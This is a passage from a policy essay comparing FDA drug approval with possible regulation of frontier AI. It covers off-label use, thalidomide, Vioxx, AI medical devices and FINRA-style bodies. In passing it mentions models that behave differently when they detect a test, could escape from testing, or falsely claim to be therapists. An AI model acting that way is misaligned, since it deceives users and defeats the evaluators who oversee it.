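The FDA may also ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the application in public and hold a nonbinding vote on it. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021. The FDA eventually approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and 33% of those they opposed. Approval after a negative vote took a median of 700 days, long enough for new evidence to appear, so it did not always mean that the FDA had overruled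 its advisers. The committees may also have predicted what officials already planned to do, so the high rate of agreement doesn't prove that they had much influence.

The FDA now consults these committees much less often. It held 14 advisory meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, according to STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. In September 2025 the head of its drug centre said of votes on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed", as quoted in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* reports that no committee then met to discuss a drug application until 30 April 2026. FDA staff can still review a drug without a committee, but the public loses a chance to hear independent experts question the evidence before the decision.

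### What approval leaves to the doctor

Suppose the FDA approves the migraine tablet for adults who have at least four migraine days a month. The label gives the dose and warns against use by people with severe liver disease. The company may now advertise the tablet for the approved use.

The FDA has decided that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a group of patients. A doctor has to decide whether they do for one person, who may be pregnant, take six other medicines or care more about avoiding drowsiness than about having fewer migraines. The trials may have excluded people like this patient. The doctor can choose an older drug or no drug, and the patient can refuse.

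A doctor can also prescribe the tablet to a 15-year-old, or for a different kind of headache. This is off-label prescribing, the use of an approved drug for a purpose, patient group or dose that its label does not cover. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for Congress, explains that this is generally legal because federal law gives the FDA power over drugs and their manufacturers, while the states regulate doctors. The Supreme Court has called the practice "an accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's role, according to *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making*.

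The manufacturer has much less freedom and could face a large penalty if it promoted the tablet for teenagers without approval. In 2018, for example, AstraZeneca settled a case in which Texas alleged that it had promoted Seroquel, an antipsychotic approved for adults, for children.

Estimates of how often doctors prescribe off-label vary widely. The best-known figure, 21% of prescriptions by office-based doctors in the United States, comes from a 2001 survey. Bodie also cites a Canadian estimate of 12% and an American one of 38%. The practice is more common where trials are scarce or doctors have few good alternatives. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* gives estimates of 50% to 75% for cancer therapies, and reports that 62% of children's outpatient visits in one large study led to an off-label prescription. Off-label use can also begin quickly, accounting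 for up to 43% of a drug's prescriptions within six months of approval in research cited by *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*.

The case for allowing off-label prescribing is strongest when a patient has tried every approved treatment, or when companies have never tested a drug in children. A ban would leave such patients without treatment while they waited for a trial that might never happen. But the 2001 survey found strong scientific support for only 27% of off-label prescriptions. A doctor's own experience is a poor substitute for scientific evidence. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* points out that one practice may have too few cases to separate a drug's effect from a placebo effect or natural recovery.

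The Canadian researchers also measured harm in about 46,000 patients. Off-label prescriptions without strong evidence led to 21.7 adverse events per 10,000 patient-months, compared with 12.5 for approved uses. When strong evidence supported the off-label use, the risk was about the same as for approved uses. This suggests that the quality of evidence matters more for patients' safety than whether a use appears on the label.

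Off-label prescribing can also discourage companies from producing that evidence. If doctors already give the migraine tablet to teenagers, the company may see little reason to pay for a trial that could show it doesn't work for them.

### Guidelines, licences and the standard of care

Doctors still have clinical guidelines to follow when they prescribe. Medical societies and other expert groups write these guidelines, which summarise the evidence and recommend treatments. A headache society might recommend trying two cheaper drugs before the new tablet. A doctor may depart from this advice if, for example, both drugs would worsen a patient's asthma.

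A guideline can become harder to ignore when insurers use it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, covers some off-label uses if recognised drug reference works support them. Bodie describes a study of 43 cancer drugs, which found that one such work accepted 451 uses, 56% of them off-label. Its editors therefore help decide which treatments patients can afford, although they cannot approve drugs or punish doctors.

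State medical boards can suspend or revoke a doctor's licence, usually for serious misconduct or incompetence, such as repeatedly prescribing opioids without examining patients. They do not review ordinary prescriptions in advance.

A harmed patient can sue for malpractice, but must show that the doctor failed to meet the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done, and that this failure caused the harm. Courts have traditionally given more weight to professional custom in medicine than they gave to the tugboat owners' custom in *T.J. Hooper*. Guidelines and drug labels can both be evidence, but neither usually settles the case. A doctor who prescribes the migraine tablet to a teenager is not automatically negligent, but one who ignores an adult patient's liver disease may be, even when prescribing the tablet for its approved use.

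Doctors also supply much of the information that regulators need after approval, because trials are too small to rule out rare harms, as the 3/*n* calculation implies. If the tablet caused liver failure in 1 in 10,000 people, trials with 3,000 people taking it would have a 74% chance of including no cases. If two million people then took it, about 200 would have liver failure.

American doctors can report suspected side effects to the FDA, but for most drugs they don't have to. Manufacturers must report those that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days of learning of them. A 2006 review of 37 studies found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. At that rate the FDA would hear of only 12 of the 200 cases. Twelve reports of a rare condition might still prompt an investigation, but officials could not work out the true rate from them, because reporting varies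 and they may not know exactly how many people took the drug.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide shows what can go wrong before approval. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961 after doctors linked it to the defects.

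In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Under a 1938 law, companies had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked, and they could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate, which kept the drug off the market.

But the law barely controlled testing. Richardson-Merrell had given more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and about 20,000 patients took them. Many of the doctors kept poor records, and some patients did not know the drug was experimental. The FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States, some of them to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad.

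In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to get FDA approval before selling them. The new rules also required researchers to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions, and gave the FDA much more control over trials.

Thalidomide returned in 1998, when the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors could prescribe it, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. In unusual cases like this, the regulator does restrict how doctors prescribe.

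### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx caused harm after the FDA approved it in May 1999. Its manufacturer, Merck, promoted it as easier on the stomach than older drugs. In a 2000 trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might have protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test this explanation.

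Doctors had less information than the FDA. The medical journal article on the trial counted only 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, because it left out three that happened after a cut-off date that its authors said they had set in advance. The FDA did not add the heart findings to the label until April 2002, after long negotiations with Merck.

The answer came from a later trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. Of the 1,287 patients taking Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. In 2005, a team led by an FDA scientist estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate applies risks measured in trials to millions of ordinary patients, but even a much lower figure would be a disaster.

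Doctors' reports were poorly suited to finding this problem. The birth defects thalidomide caused were otherwise so rare that a few cases were enough to alarm an alert doctor. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug. Detecting the extra heart attacks required a comparison group.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order studies and label changes after approval, instead of having to negotiate for them. Congress also required companies to publish the results of many trials, usually within a year of completion. But compliance has been poor. Kaplan found that for drugs approved from 2016 to 2024, the average delay before results appeared was more than a year.

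### Shared guidelines and separate decisions

A company that wants to sell the migraine tablet in Europe and Japan needs separate approval in each. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990, partly so that companies would not have to repeat the same tests for each regulator. Regulators from other countries, including China and Brazil, have since joined.

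Experts from the regulators and industry draft each ICH guideline, and the regulators then consult the public in their own countries or regions. Only the regulators adopt the final version. Each regulator then puts it into effect under its own law, because the ICH has no power to enforce it.

One of the most important guidelines covers good clinical practice, the rules for running trials ethically and keeping reliable records. The ICH adopted the first version in 1996 and the latest major revision in January 2025. EU law requires companies to take the guideline into account, whereas the FDA publishes ICH texts as legally non-binding guidance. But the FDA's own regulations require the essential parts of good clinical practice, such as ethical review and informed consent. The FDA can therefore insist, as it does in *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026), that "all clinical trials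 of investigational products" submitted to it follow good clinical practice.

Adopting the same standard does not guarantee that everyone follows it. The FDA finds it harder and more expensive to inspect trial sites abroad, especially without warning, and some host countries have less capacity to supervise trials themselves.

The ICH also created a common format for applications, the Common Technical Document. It has five parts: regional paperwork, summaries, manufacturing data, animal and laboratory studies, and clinical trials. Only the first part is specific to each region, so the migraine company can send largely the same evidence to the FDA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Japan's regulator. The EMA evaluates the drug for the European Union, and the European Commission makes the legal decision.

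Regulators who receive the same evidence usually reach the same conclusion. A comparison of applications from 2014 to 2016 found that the FDA and EMA agreed on more than 90% of approval decisions. But each can decide differently, as happened with aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced deposits of a protein called amyloid in the brain. The FDA's advisory committee had voted almost unanimously against the drug, as Daval and colleagues note. The EMA's expert committee recommended refusal that December, because the main trials had conflicting results and nobody had established that removing amyloid helped patients. Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022. American doctors could still prescribe the drug, but Medicare would pay for it only in clinical trials.

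## How far the drug approval comparison fits AI

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that new AI models might have to be proven safe before release, as drugs must be for FDA approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already proposed a licensing agency for the most capable AI systems at a Senate hearing in 2023. His testimony appears in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

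Hassett's version overstates what the FDA does. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its known risks for a particular use. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so a reviewer would have no definite benefits to weigh against its risks.

A more careful argument for drug-style approval of frontier models has five premises:

1. The product can cause serious harm.
2. Buyers cannot judge its safety for themselves.
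3. Tests before release can reveal enough about the danger.
4. A regulator can judge those tests.
5. The harm that approval prevents is worth more than the delay it causes.

The potential for serious harm would not justify drug-style approval without the other premises. Kitchen knives can kill, but regulators don't need to run trials on each new one, because buyers already know what a knife can do.

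### Serious harm and uninformed buyers

AISI's Zero Energy results show that frontier models can cause serious harm. A dangerous drug mostly injures the patient who takes it, but the harm from a model often falls on people who did not choose to use it, such as hospital patients who suffer when a criminal uses a model to break into the hospital's network. The case for regulation is therefore stronger in one respect than it is for drugs, because better information for buyers would not solve the problem and would make a model that is good at hacking more attractive to criminals.

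Buyers can judge an AI system's quality better than patients can judge a pill's. A law firm can try a model on last year's contracts and see within a day whether the summaries are good, while a patient cannot feel the early stages of liver damage. But rare failures are much harder to notice. If an app gives one dangerous answer in 1,000, someone who asks it ten questions a week will see one about every two years on average, and may not recognise it.

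### Whether tests reveal enough

The comparison is weakest when it comes to knowing which harms to test for. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that drug trials mostly look for harms doctors already know how to detect. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and have standard ways to measure it and estimate its probability. In practice, the list of things that could go wrong with a new drug is manageable, even though it is endless in theory.

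With frontier models, testers may be able to name a harm, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, but not say how likely it is. They may also fail to imagine a harm at all. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, none of which included a severe enough fall in house prices.

Testers can run the same AI model thousands of times without risking a volunteer's health, which is a big advantage over drug trials. Tests before release can reveal a lot about frequent, visible failures, such as wrong doses from a medicines app. More runs help less with a catastrophe that nobody can safely stage, or with a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

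A model's success in a capability test proves more than a failure does, as with Zero Energy, so a regulator would have much better grounds for refusing a frontier model than for approving one.

### Whether a regulator could judge, and the price of waiting

A drug company has to tell the FDA about a compound before the first human trial, but Company A can train a model without telling anyone outside the company. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could detect the largest training runs, because these runs need so much computing power that data centre owners would notice. A small team that retrains an existing model would be much harder to spot.

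A regulator also needs people who can understand the results. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce oversees frontier AI. But a far smaller staff might be enough for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and AISI, a government body, has already built a test that separates one generation of models from the next. The comparison's premise is plausible for cyberattacks, but it will remain doubtful for loss of control until someone invents a test whose results are worth judging.

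The harm from delay depends on how long a review takes. The FDA takes six to ten months to review a drug. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would more than quadruple during a ten-month review. A model would be badly out of date by the time it reached customers, including the security teams that wanted it for defence. A 30-day review would do far less harm, since the same trend implies growth of about 16% in that time.

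Delaying the sale of an AI model also protects the public less than delaying the sale of a drug. A tablet waiting for approval cannot harm the public, but a model waiting for approval can write code inside the company or escape from a test, and thieves can steal its weights. If the rule applied only to sales, customers would lose the benefits of the model while some of the worst risks remained. Requiring approval is worth the delay for a model that has shown a dangerous ability in tests and whose safeguards are unfinished, as long as the rule also covers internal use, but it probably isn't for an ordinary chatbot update.

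### What the regulator would be approving

The FDA approves a molecule that stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, but an AI model can change between testing and use. Carpenter and Ezell note that retraining can alter a model's behaviour, and so can the software built around it. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product.

Accidents can also be harder to learn from with AI than with drugs. If 12 doctors report liver failure in patients taking a migraine tablet, officials can add the reports together because every patient took the same drug. Twelve reports about an AI model might involve 12 different combinations of version, instructions and tools, so officials would struggle to tell whether they had found one fault or several.

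Enforcement is the other main obstacle. Pharmacies and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely, while a developer abroad can put a model's weights online for anyone to download. Carpenter and Ezell consider common international requirements much more important for AI than for drugs, because one country's approval process would do little to protect it from a model that another country allowed.

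Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. The FDA started with much weaker powers than it has now. A 1906 law let the federal government remove bad medicines from sale but gave it no veto over new ones, and proof that a drug worked became compulsory only in 1962. Testing methods improved over the same decades. Governments could begin similarly with AI, using registration and incident reports, learning which tests predict harm, and adding a veto later. Carpenter and Ezell also describe how European drug regulators, once less strict than the FDA, moved towards the American standard, so differences between countries do not always drive standards down.

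Gradual learning works only if the disasters are small enough to learn from. Thalidomide did terrible harm, but Congress could still respond to it. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe AI risks might leave no chance to respond. That is a good reason to introduce the power to refuse approval early on for the few dangers that testers can already measure, and to let the rest of the regime develop with the science.

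### Approval as a way of getting information

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, focuses on how approval changes what companies learn about their products, rather than arguing for or against a new AI agency. Before the FDA, drug makers had little reason to pay for studies of how their products worked. Once they could not sell a drug without such studies, they paid for them, and over time the results built a body of knowledge that doctors and rival scientists could use.

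On this account, a large technology company has more to fear from losing a launch than from a fine, because it can treat fines like the small penalties in S.B. 53 as a routine expense. A company with more products in development has a further reason to cooperate, because it will deal with the same regulator again.

The institute also wants evidence that AI products work. AI policy has concentrated on harm, but nobody can weigh risks against benefits if the only evidence of benefit is a company's advertising. This is a fair criticism of most of the texts a shared rulebook would draw on, which cover dangerous abilities at length but contain very little on whether products work.

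A government could get much of this information without claiming to know which models are safe, by requiring a complete file of test results before release and refusing only incomplete files. The EU Code's report to the AI Office is close to this, although companies can sometimes send the full version after launch. A filing requirement would still be useful if the tests predicted harm badly, because outsiders could study the results and find out why.

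But a company that only has to file documents can file bad ones, and a regulator loses much of its influence once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

The AI Now Institute thinks approval suits finished applications better than the general models underneath them, because a general model has too many possible harms to list in advance. For those models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system, and at a minimum requiring documentation of each model and its training data. This view is persuasive for most harms but less so for cyberattacks, because the ability AISI measured belongs to the model itself and will appear in any application that lacks good safeguards.

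### Political control

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that under an "FDA for AI", officials would use approval to punish companies they disliked, and established companies would capture the regulator. Giving officials a veto is more dangerous for AI than for most products because models produce speech. A government that could block a model could also press its developer to change what the model tells people about politics.

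Londoño's own example, however, comes from a system without formal approval. After officials restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, the company found the order too complicated to enforce and shut the models down for everyone. It then had to negotiate privately to restore access. The government had not published any standard that the models had failed, and it gave its evidence verbally. Londoño concludes that this "licensing system in disguise" is in some ways worse than the FDA, which has to give technical reasons and answer to Congress.

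Supporters of approval can accept nearly all of this. If a government can already stop a model, a statute would limit that power if it included published thresholds, a decision deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. Londoño also wants Congress to pass a statute, but a narrower one that applies only to significant risks.

A statute would not remove the problem. The FDA recently retreated from public advisory meetings without any new law, so an administration can weaken a formal process from inside. Industry can also gain influence. Drug companies' fees help pay for the FDA's reviews, and the AI Now Institute objects that the agency has to answer to those companies for its budget. An AI regulator funded this way would depend on only a few frontier developers, so each would have more influence than a typical drug company has. The political objection is strongest against a regulator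 with broad discretion to decide whether a model is "safe", and much weaker against one that can refuse approval only when a model crosses a published threshold without the required safeguards.

### Who corresponds to the prescribing doctor

Drug approval also depends on doctors and insurers outside the FDA. The AI Now Institute calls them a second line of defence because they can decline to recommend or pay for a drug that the agency should not have approved. Most of the roles in medicine have only a partial counterpart in AI.

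| Role in medicine | Nearest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company | Developer | Often changes the product after release |
| FDA | CAISI or the European AI Office | CAISI cannot refuse a model; the AI Office acts mostly after release |
| Doctor running a trial | Outside evaluator | Usually tests the model on tasks, without patients or customers |
| Ethics committee | Nobody | A company can run a dangerous test without outside permission |
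| Prescribing doctor | Deployer, professional user or nobody | No licence to supervise AI |
| State medical board | Nobody, for most uses | Cannot stop a careless deployer from working |
| Health insurer | Business insurer or large customer | Rarely controls what an individual can use |
| Patient | User, or a person the system affects | May not know that anyone is using AI |

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads chest X-rays and drafts a report for a radiologist to sign. The radiologist is the closest counterpart to the prescribing doctor, because they are trained to spot a bad report and could lose their licence. But a doctor chooses a drug for each patient, and here the hospital has chosen one tool for all of them. As the deployer, the hospital should check that the tool works on its own patients and scanners. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive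 that large teaching hospitals do a lot of this checking. A small rural hospital may have nobody able to do it.

The radiologist's check can also become a formality. If the tool is right 99 times in a row, a busy radiologist will look less carefully the hundredth time. Drug approval has no close parallel, because a reliable drug does not make the doctor worse at noticing when it fails.

A general chatbot has no prescriber. Someone who asks it about chest pain decides whether to use it, describes the symptoms, interprets the answer and acts on it. The nearest comparison is a medicine sold without a prescription, which regulators allow when ordinary people can choose and use it safely from the label, but no label could cover everything people ask a chatbot. An expert told FDA advisers that nearly a quarter of the language model users in one study had used a model for their mental health. Some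 commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, and MedTech Dive reports that these products are currently outside the FDA's remit.

A coding agent falls somewhere in between. The software engineer who uses it understands code, chooses which systems it can reach, and can stop it. The agent's permissions are a little like a dose, since an agent that can only suggest changes is much less dangerous than one that can delete a database. But engineers need no licence, and the agent may take hundreds of actions while its user is away. The engineer also mainly protects their employer. If the agent breaks into another company's network, the people harmed have no relationship with the engineer and no professional board to complain to.

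Without a trained person between product and user, the most obvious loss is judgement about each user. A doctor knows that a patient has kidney disease, which a chatbot may not ask about, and can refuse a patient who seems to want opioids to sell. OpenAI tries to replace that screening with extra vetting for people who want fuller access to its cyber models, but it is both the seller and the prescriber, and it earns money from each customer it accepts.

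Users without training are also worse at recognising harm. Even doctors report few adverse reactions, and a patient who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never connect it with the illness that follows. Unlike drug companies, developers can search their records of conversations for signs of trouble. A rulebook could require them to do so, protect users' privacy and report what they find. Nobody can run these searches for a model that people use on their own computers.

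### How the FDA clears AI devices now

The FDA already regulates AI in medicine, mostly under its rules for devices, which are much less demanding than those for drugs. It had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, according to MedTech Dive. None of them used generative AI, which produces new text or images.

More than 96% of AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), according to American Hospital Association figures reported by 24x7 Magazine. A company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. For example, a company might get clearance for software that finds bleeding in brain scans without testing it on new patients. It could instead run the software on stored scans and compare the results with those of an older program, which may have reached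 the market the same way.

*Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised AI devices, or 43%, and found that only 22 had been through a randomised trial. Some companies may have given the FDA results that they never published. Testing on stored scans is reasonable for a tool that only measures an image, but it gives much less evidence about whether doctors make better decisions with the tool.

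Anyone who wants an "FDA for AI" should therefore specify which part of the FDA they mean. If regulators treated frontier models the way the FDA treats most AI devices, a developer could argue that its new model was much like the last one. That argument is weak because one generation can fail Zero Energy and the next can solve it.

### Examining a device like a doctor

Generative AI does not fit the device procedure well, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything a user might type. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper on alternatives. It is not guidance and changes no policy. The agency left open whether it has the legal power to carry out the ideas.

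*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA would first sort devices by risk on two scales: how much the device does by itself, and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. If Company A's medicines app only explained what a drug was for, it would be low on the first scale. It would rank higher if it told users how many tablets to take, higher again if it prepared prescriptions for a doctor to approve, and highest if it issued them alone. A disclaimer telling users to talk to their doctor would not lower the ranking.

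The device would then be tested on benchmarks covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and performance across patient groups, which Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) likens to a medical licensing exam. Clinical confirmation follows, and resembles a young doctor's supervised practice. Depending on the risk, the company might test the device on old patient records, have it talk to actors playing patients, or run it alongside doctors without affecting care. The riskiest devices might need a study with new patients.

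Testing a medical AI model is more like examining a doctor than approving a drug. A trial measures what a drug does to patients with one condition, while an exam samples a doctor's knowledge, and examiners assume that a doctor who passes can handle similar cases. That assumption is less reliable for a model, which may answer a specialist's question correctly but fail on an easy one that a patient words badly. Bean and colleagues found this kind of gap in the models they tested, which did far better alone than when members of the public used them. Clinical confirmation with real users is therefore the more important half of the FDA's idea, and a company whose model scores well on an exam should still have to do it.

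The FDA would test the finished device in its intended use, not only the general model inside it (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A device maker may know little about a model it rents from another company, so the FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential technical files for reviewers to consult when a device uses the model. Filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A frontier rulebook could use the same arrangement for agents that combine several companies' models.

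The passing score might be the performance of a median clinician or of an expert panel. A device that only matches the median is worse than half of all clinicians, so a hospital with good doctors could get worse results by relying on it. A fault in a popular model can also appear in every hospital that uses it on the same day, rather than affecting only one doctor's patients. A sensible standard would limit the worst errors as well as the average error.

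The comparison with doctors also raises a legal question, because a device that prescribes by itself does work that the states license. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over such devices. If the FDA cleared one, it is unclear who could revoke its "licence" after a series of bad prescriptions.

### Monitoring, changes and the response to the FDA's ideas

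A doctor's licence lasts for years, but a model can get worse when its developer updates it or when the hospital's patients change. The FDA is considering repeated benchmarks after launch, reviews by clinicians of a sample of outputs, and checks for declining performance. Companies could also submit a change control plan, which describes the updates they expect to make and how they will test each one. An update within the plan would not need a new application. This would suit frontier models well, because small updates could avoid a full review, but the company could not decide afterwards which updates counted as small.

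The agency might accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the device centre has offered this bargain before but been reluctant to go through with it. The reluctance is understandable, because companies completed few of the promised drug studies on time. The bargain is reasonable for a tool that drafts notes, where a doctor can correct an error, but bad for a device that prescribes on its own. Permission to sell any device should expire if the monitoring results do not arrive.

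The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, MedTech Dive reports. Companies in the pilot can collect data from real patients without the authorisation usually required before sale. One of them, Limbic, offers telephone therapy with an AI voice agent.

The disagreements were clear by the time the FDA's consultation closed on 19 October 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk scales but rejects general "competency". The Chamber wants tests of the specific tasks a device performs. This objection is sound, because a general score could hide a failure at the one task that matters to a patient. The Chamber also warns that companies will design products to fall just inside a lower risk category. Frontier developers could similarly keep training compute just below a regulatory threshold.

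Hospitals and doctors' groups were more concerned with blame. They want developers to answer for a device's safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They are right about faults in the model, which a radiologist cannot inspect. But only the hospital knows whether it is using the tool on kinds of patients the developer never tested it on, so the hospital should remain responsible for that choice.

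The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, by the professional society RAPS. In early November it was still planning its policy, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### What to copy from drug approval

Of the drug approval rules, those on evidence apply best to AI. They require developers to submit every study, use a common format and allow inspections of the original data, and nothing about AI makes these requirements unsuitable. They would be useful even in a country whose government had no power to refuse approval for a model.

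The power to refuse approval needs more changes. It should apply to a particular version of a model, together with its safeguards and tools, and start before internal use. Reviews should take weeks, and a major change should trigger a new one. The regulator should also answer a narrower question than the FDA does, such as whether a model has crossed a cyberattack threshold without adequate safeguards. A court could review that answer, whereas judging whether a general model's benefits outweigh all its risks invites guesswork and political pressure.

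Full approval on the drug model is realistic only for products with a stated use, such as the medicines app, where reviewers know what harm to look for and can run a trial with ordinary users. Drug approval also relies on a trained prescriber. General chatbots don't have one, so the developer has to build more of the protection into the product. A developer also can't recall an open-weight model, as Merck did with Vioxx, once people have downloaded it.

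## Who would write the rules and check compliance

The FDA decides what evidence it requires for a drug, reviews that evidence, inspects the people who produced it and rejects drugs that don't meet its standards. No American body has all of these powers over frontier AI, and several proposed bodies would have only some of them.

A shared rulebook creates four jobs: writing standards, running tests, certifying auditors and punishing breaches. Suppose the rulebook requires safeguards for any model that solves at least 20% of the tasks in a cyberattack test. Somebody has to choose the tasks and the 20% threshold, and somebody has to run the test on Company A's new model. If outside auditors run it, somebody has to decide which auditors are competent. If the model solves 30% of the tasks and Company A releases it without the required safeguards, somebody has to be able to fine the company or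 stop the sale.

One body could do all four jobs, but it would often be checking its own work. A committee that wrote a weak test would be reluctant to find that dangerous models pass it. A certifier that also sold audits would have a reason to reject competing auditors. But separating the jobs could slow feedback. Testers are the first to notice that models have outgrown a test, and the people who write the tests need to hear about it within weeks.

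### Four kinds of body

| | Government agency | Formal standards organisation | Independent auditors | Self-regulatory organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows classified threats, but struggles to match developers' pay | Experts from many fields and countries | Good, but few qualified firms | Can pay well and consult members' staff |
| Independence | From companies, though not from politicians | No single company controls the vote | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | Depends on its board and its supervisor |
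| Access to models | By agreement, unless a law requires it | None | Whatever the contract allows | A condition of membership |
| Speed | Weeks for a test, often years for a regulation | Often about three years for a standard | Weeks | Months, or longer if a government must approve its rules |
| Power | Fines and bans, if a statute provides them | None | Can refuse a certificate | Can expel members |

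A formal standards organisation is suited to writing rules, but not to checking or enforcing compliance. INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, has started work on a framework for managing frontier AI risks. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. A university researcher or a small developer can therefore object to a draft before it becomes a standard, which is harder when a few companies write the rules among themselves. But INCITS cannot inspect a company's model or fine the company for ignoring the standard.

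Auditors can look inside a company, but they need somebody else's standard to judge it by. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes an effort called Appia, which will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can apply. Such criteria are useful because two auditors who interpret "adequate safeguards" differently will reach different verdicts on the same filter.

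Only a government can punish a company that refuses to cooperate. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from an American advocacy group, would have a federal regulator set binding standards using advice from industry and independent researchers. The regulator could never lower a standard it had set. It could also act in emergencies that the standards did not cover, subject to prompt court review. The ban on lowering standards would protect them from an administration friendly to the industry, but it would also prevent the regulator from correcting a threshold that turned out to be far too strict.

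### How FINRA works

Most proposals for an AI self-regulatory organisation copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA has more than 3,250 member firms, according to its *Serving Investors and Members* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, supervises it.

A new firm that wants to sell shares to the public must register with the SEC and, in practice, join FINRA. Before the firm opens, FINRA reviews its business plan, its systems and its employees' disciplinary records. The firm's brokers must pass FINRA's exams. Once the firm is open, FINRA inspects it at least every four years, and as often as every year if it seems risky. If the firm cheats its customers, FINRA can suspend it, expel it or order it to repay them. An expelled firm can no longer lawfully deal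 with the public, because only members may do so.

FINRA drafts its own rules with advice from 13 standing committees, but the SEC has to approve them, usually after public comment. The SEC also inspects FINRA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *SEC’s Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024) that the SEC had begun 21 inspections of FINRA in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. They covered subjects such as how FINRA manages conflicts of interest. Congress requires GAO to do this kind of review every three years.

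People from outside the industry hold a majority of the seats on FINRA's board, and they are not allowed to have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm. Most of the other seats go to people from member firms of different sizes, and the members elect some of them.

Members provide much of FINRA's money through fees that rise with their revenue and with trading. FINRA (2026) budgeted for operating revenue of $1,623 million for the year, or about $500,000 per member firm, although large firms pay far more than small ones. FINRA also has a large investment portfolio, which earned $222.2 million of its $252.8 million net income in 2025. FINRA gave members $150 million in rebates that year (FINRA, 2026).

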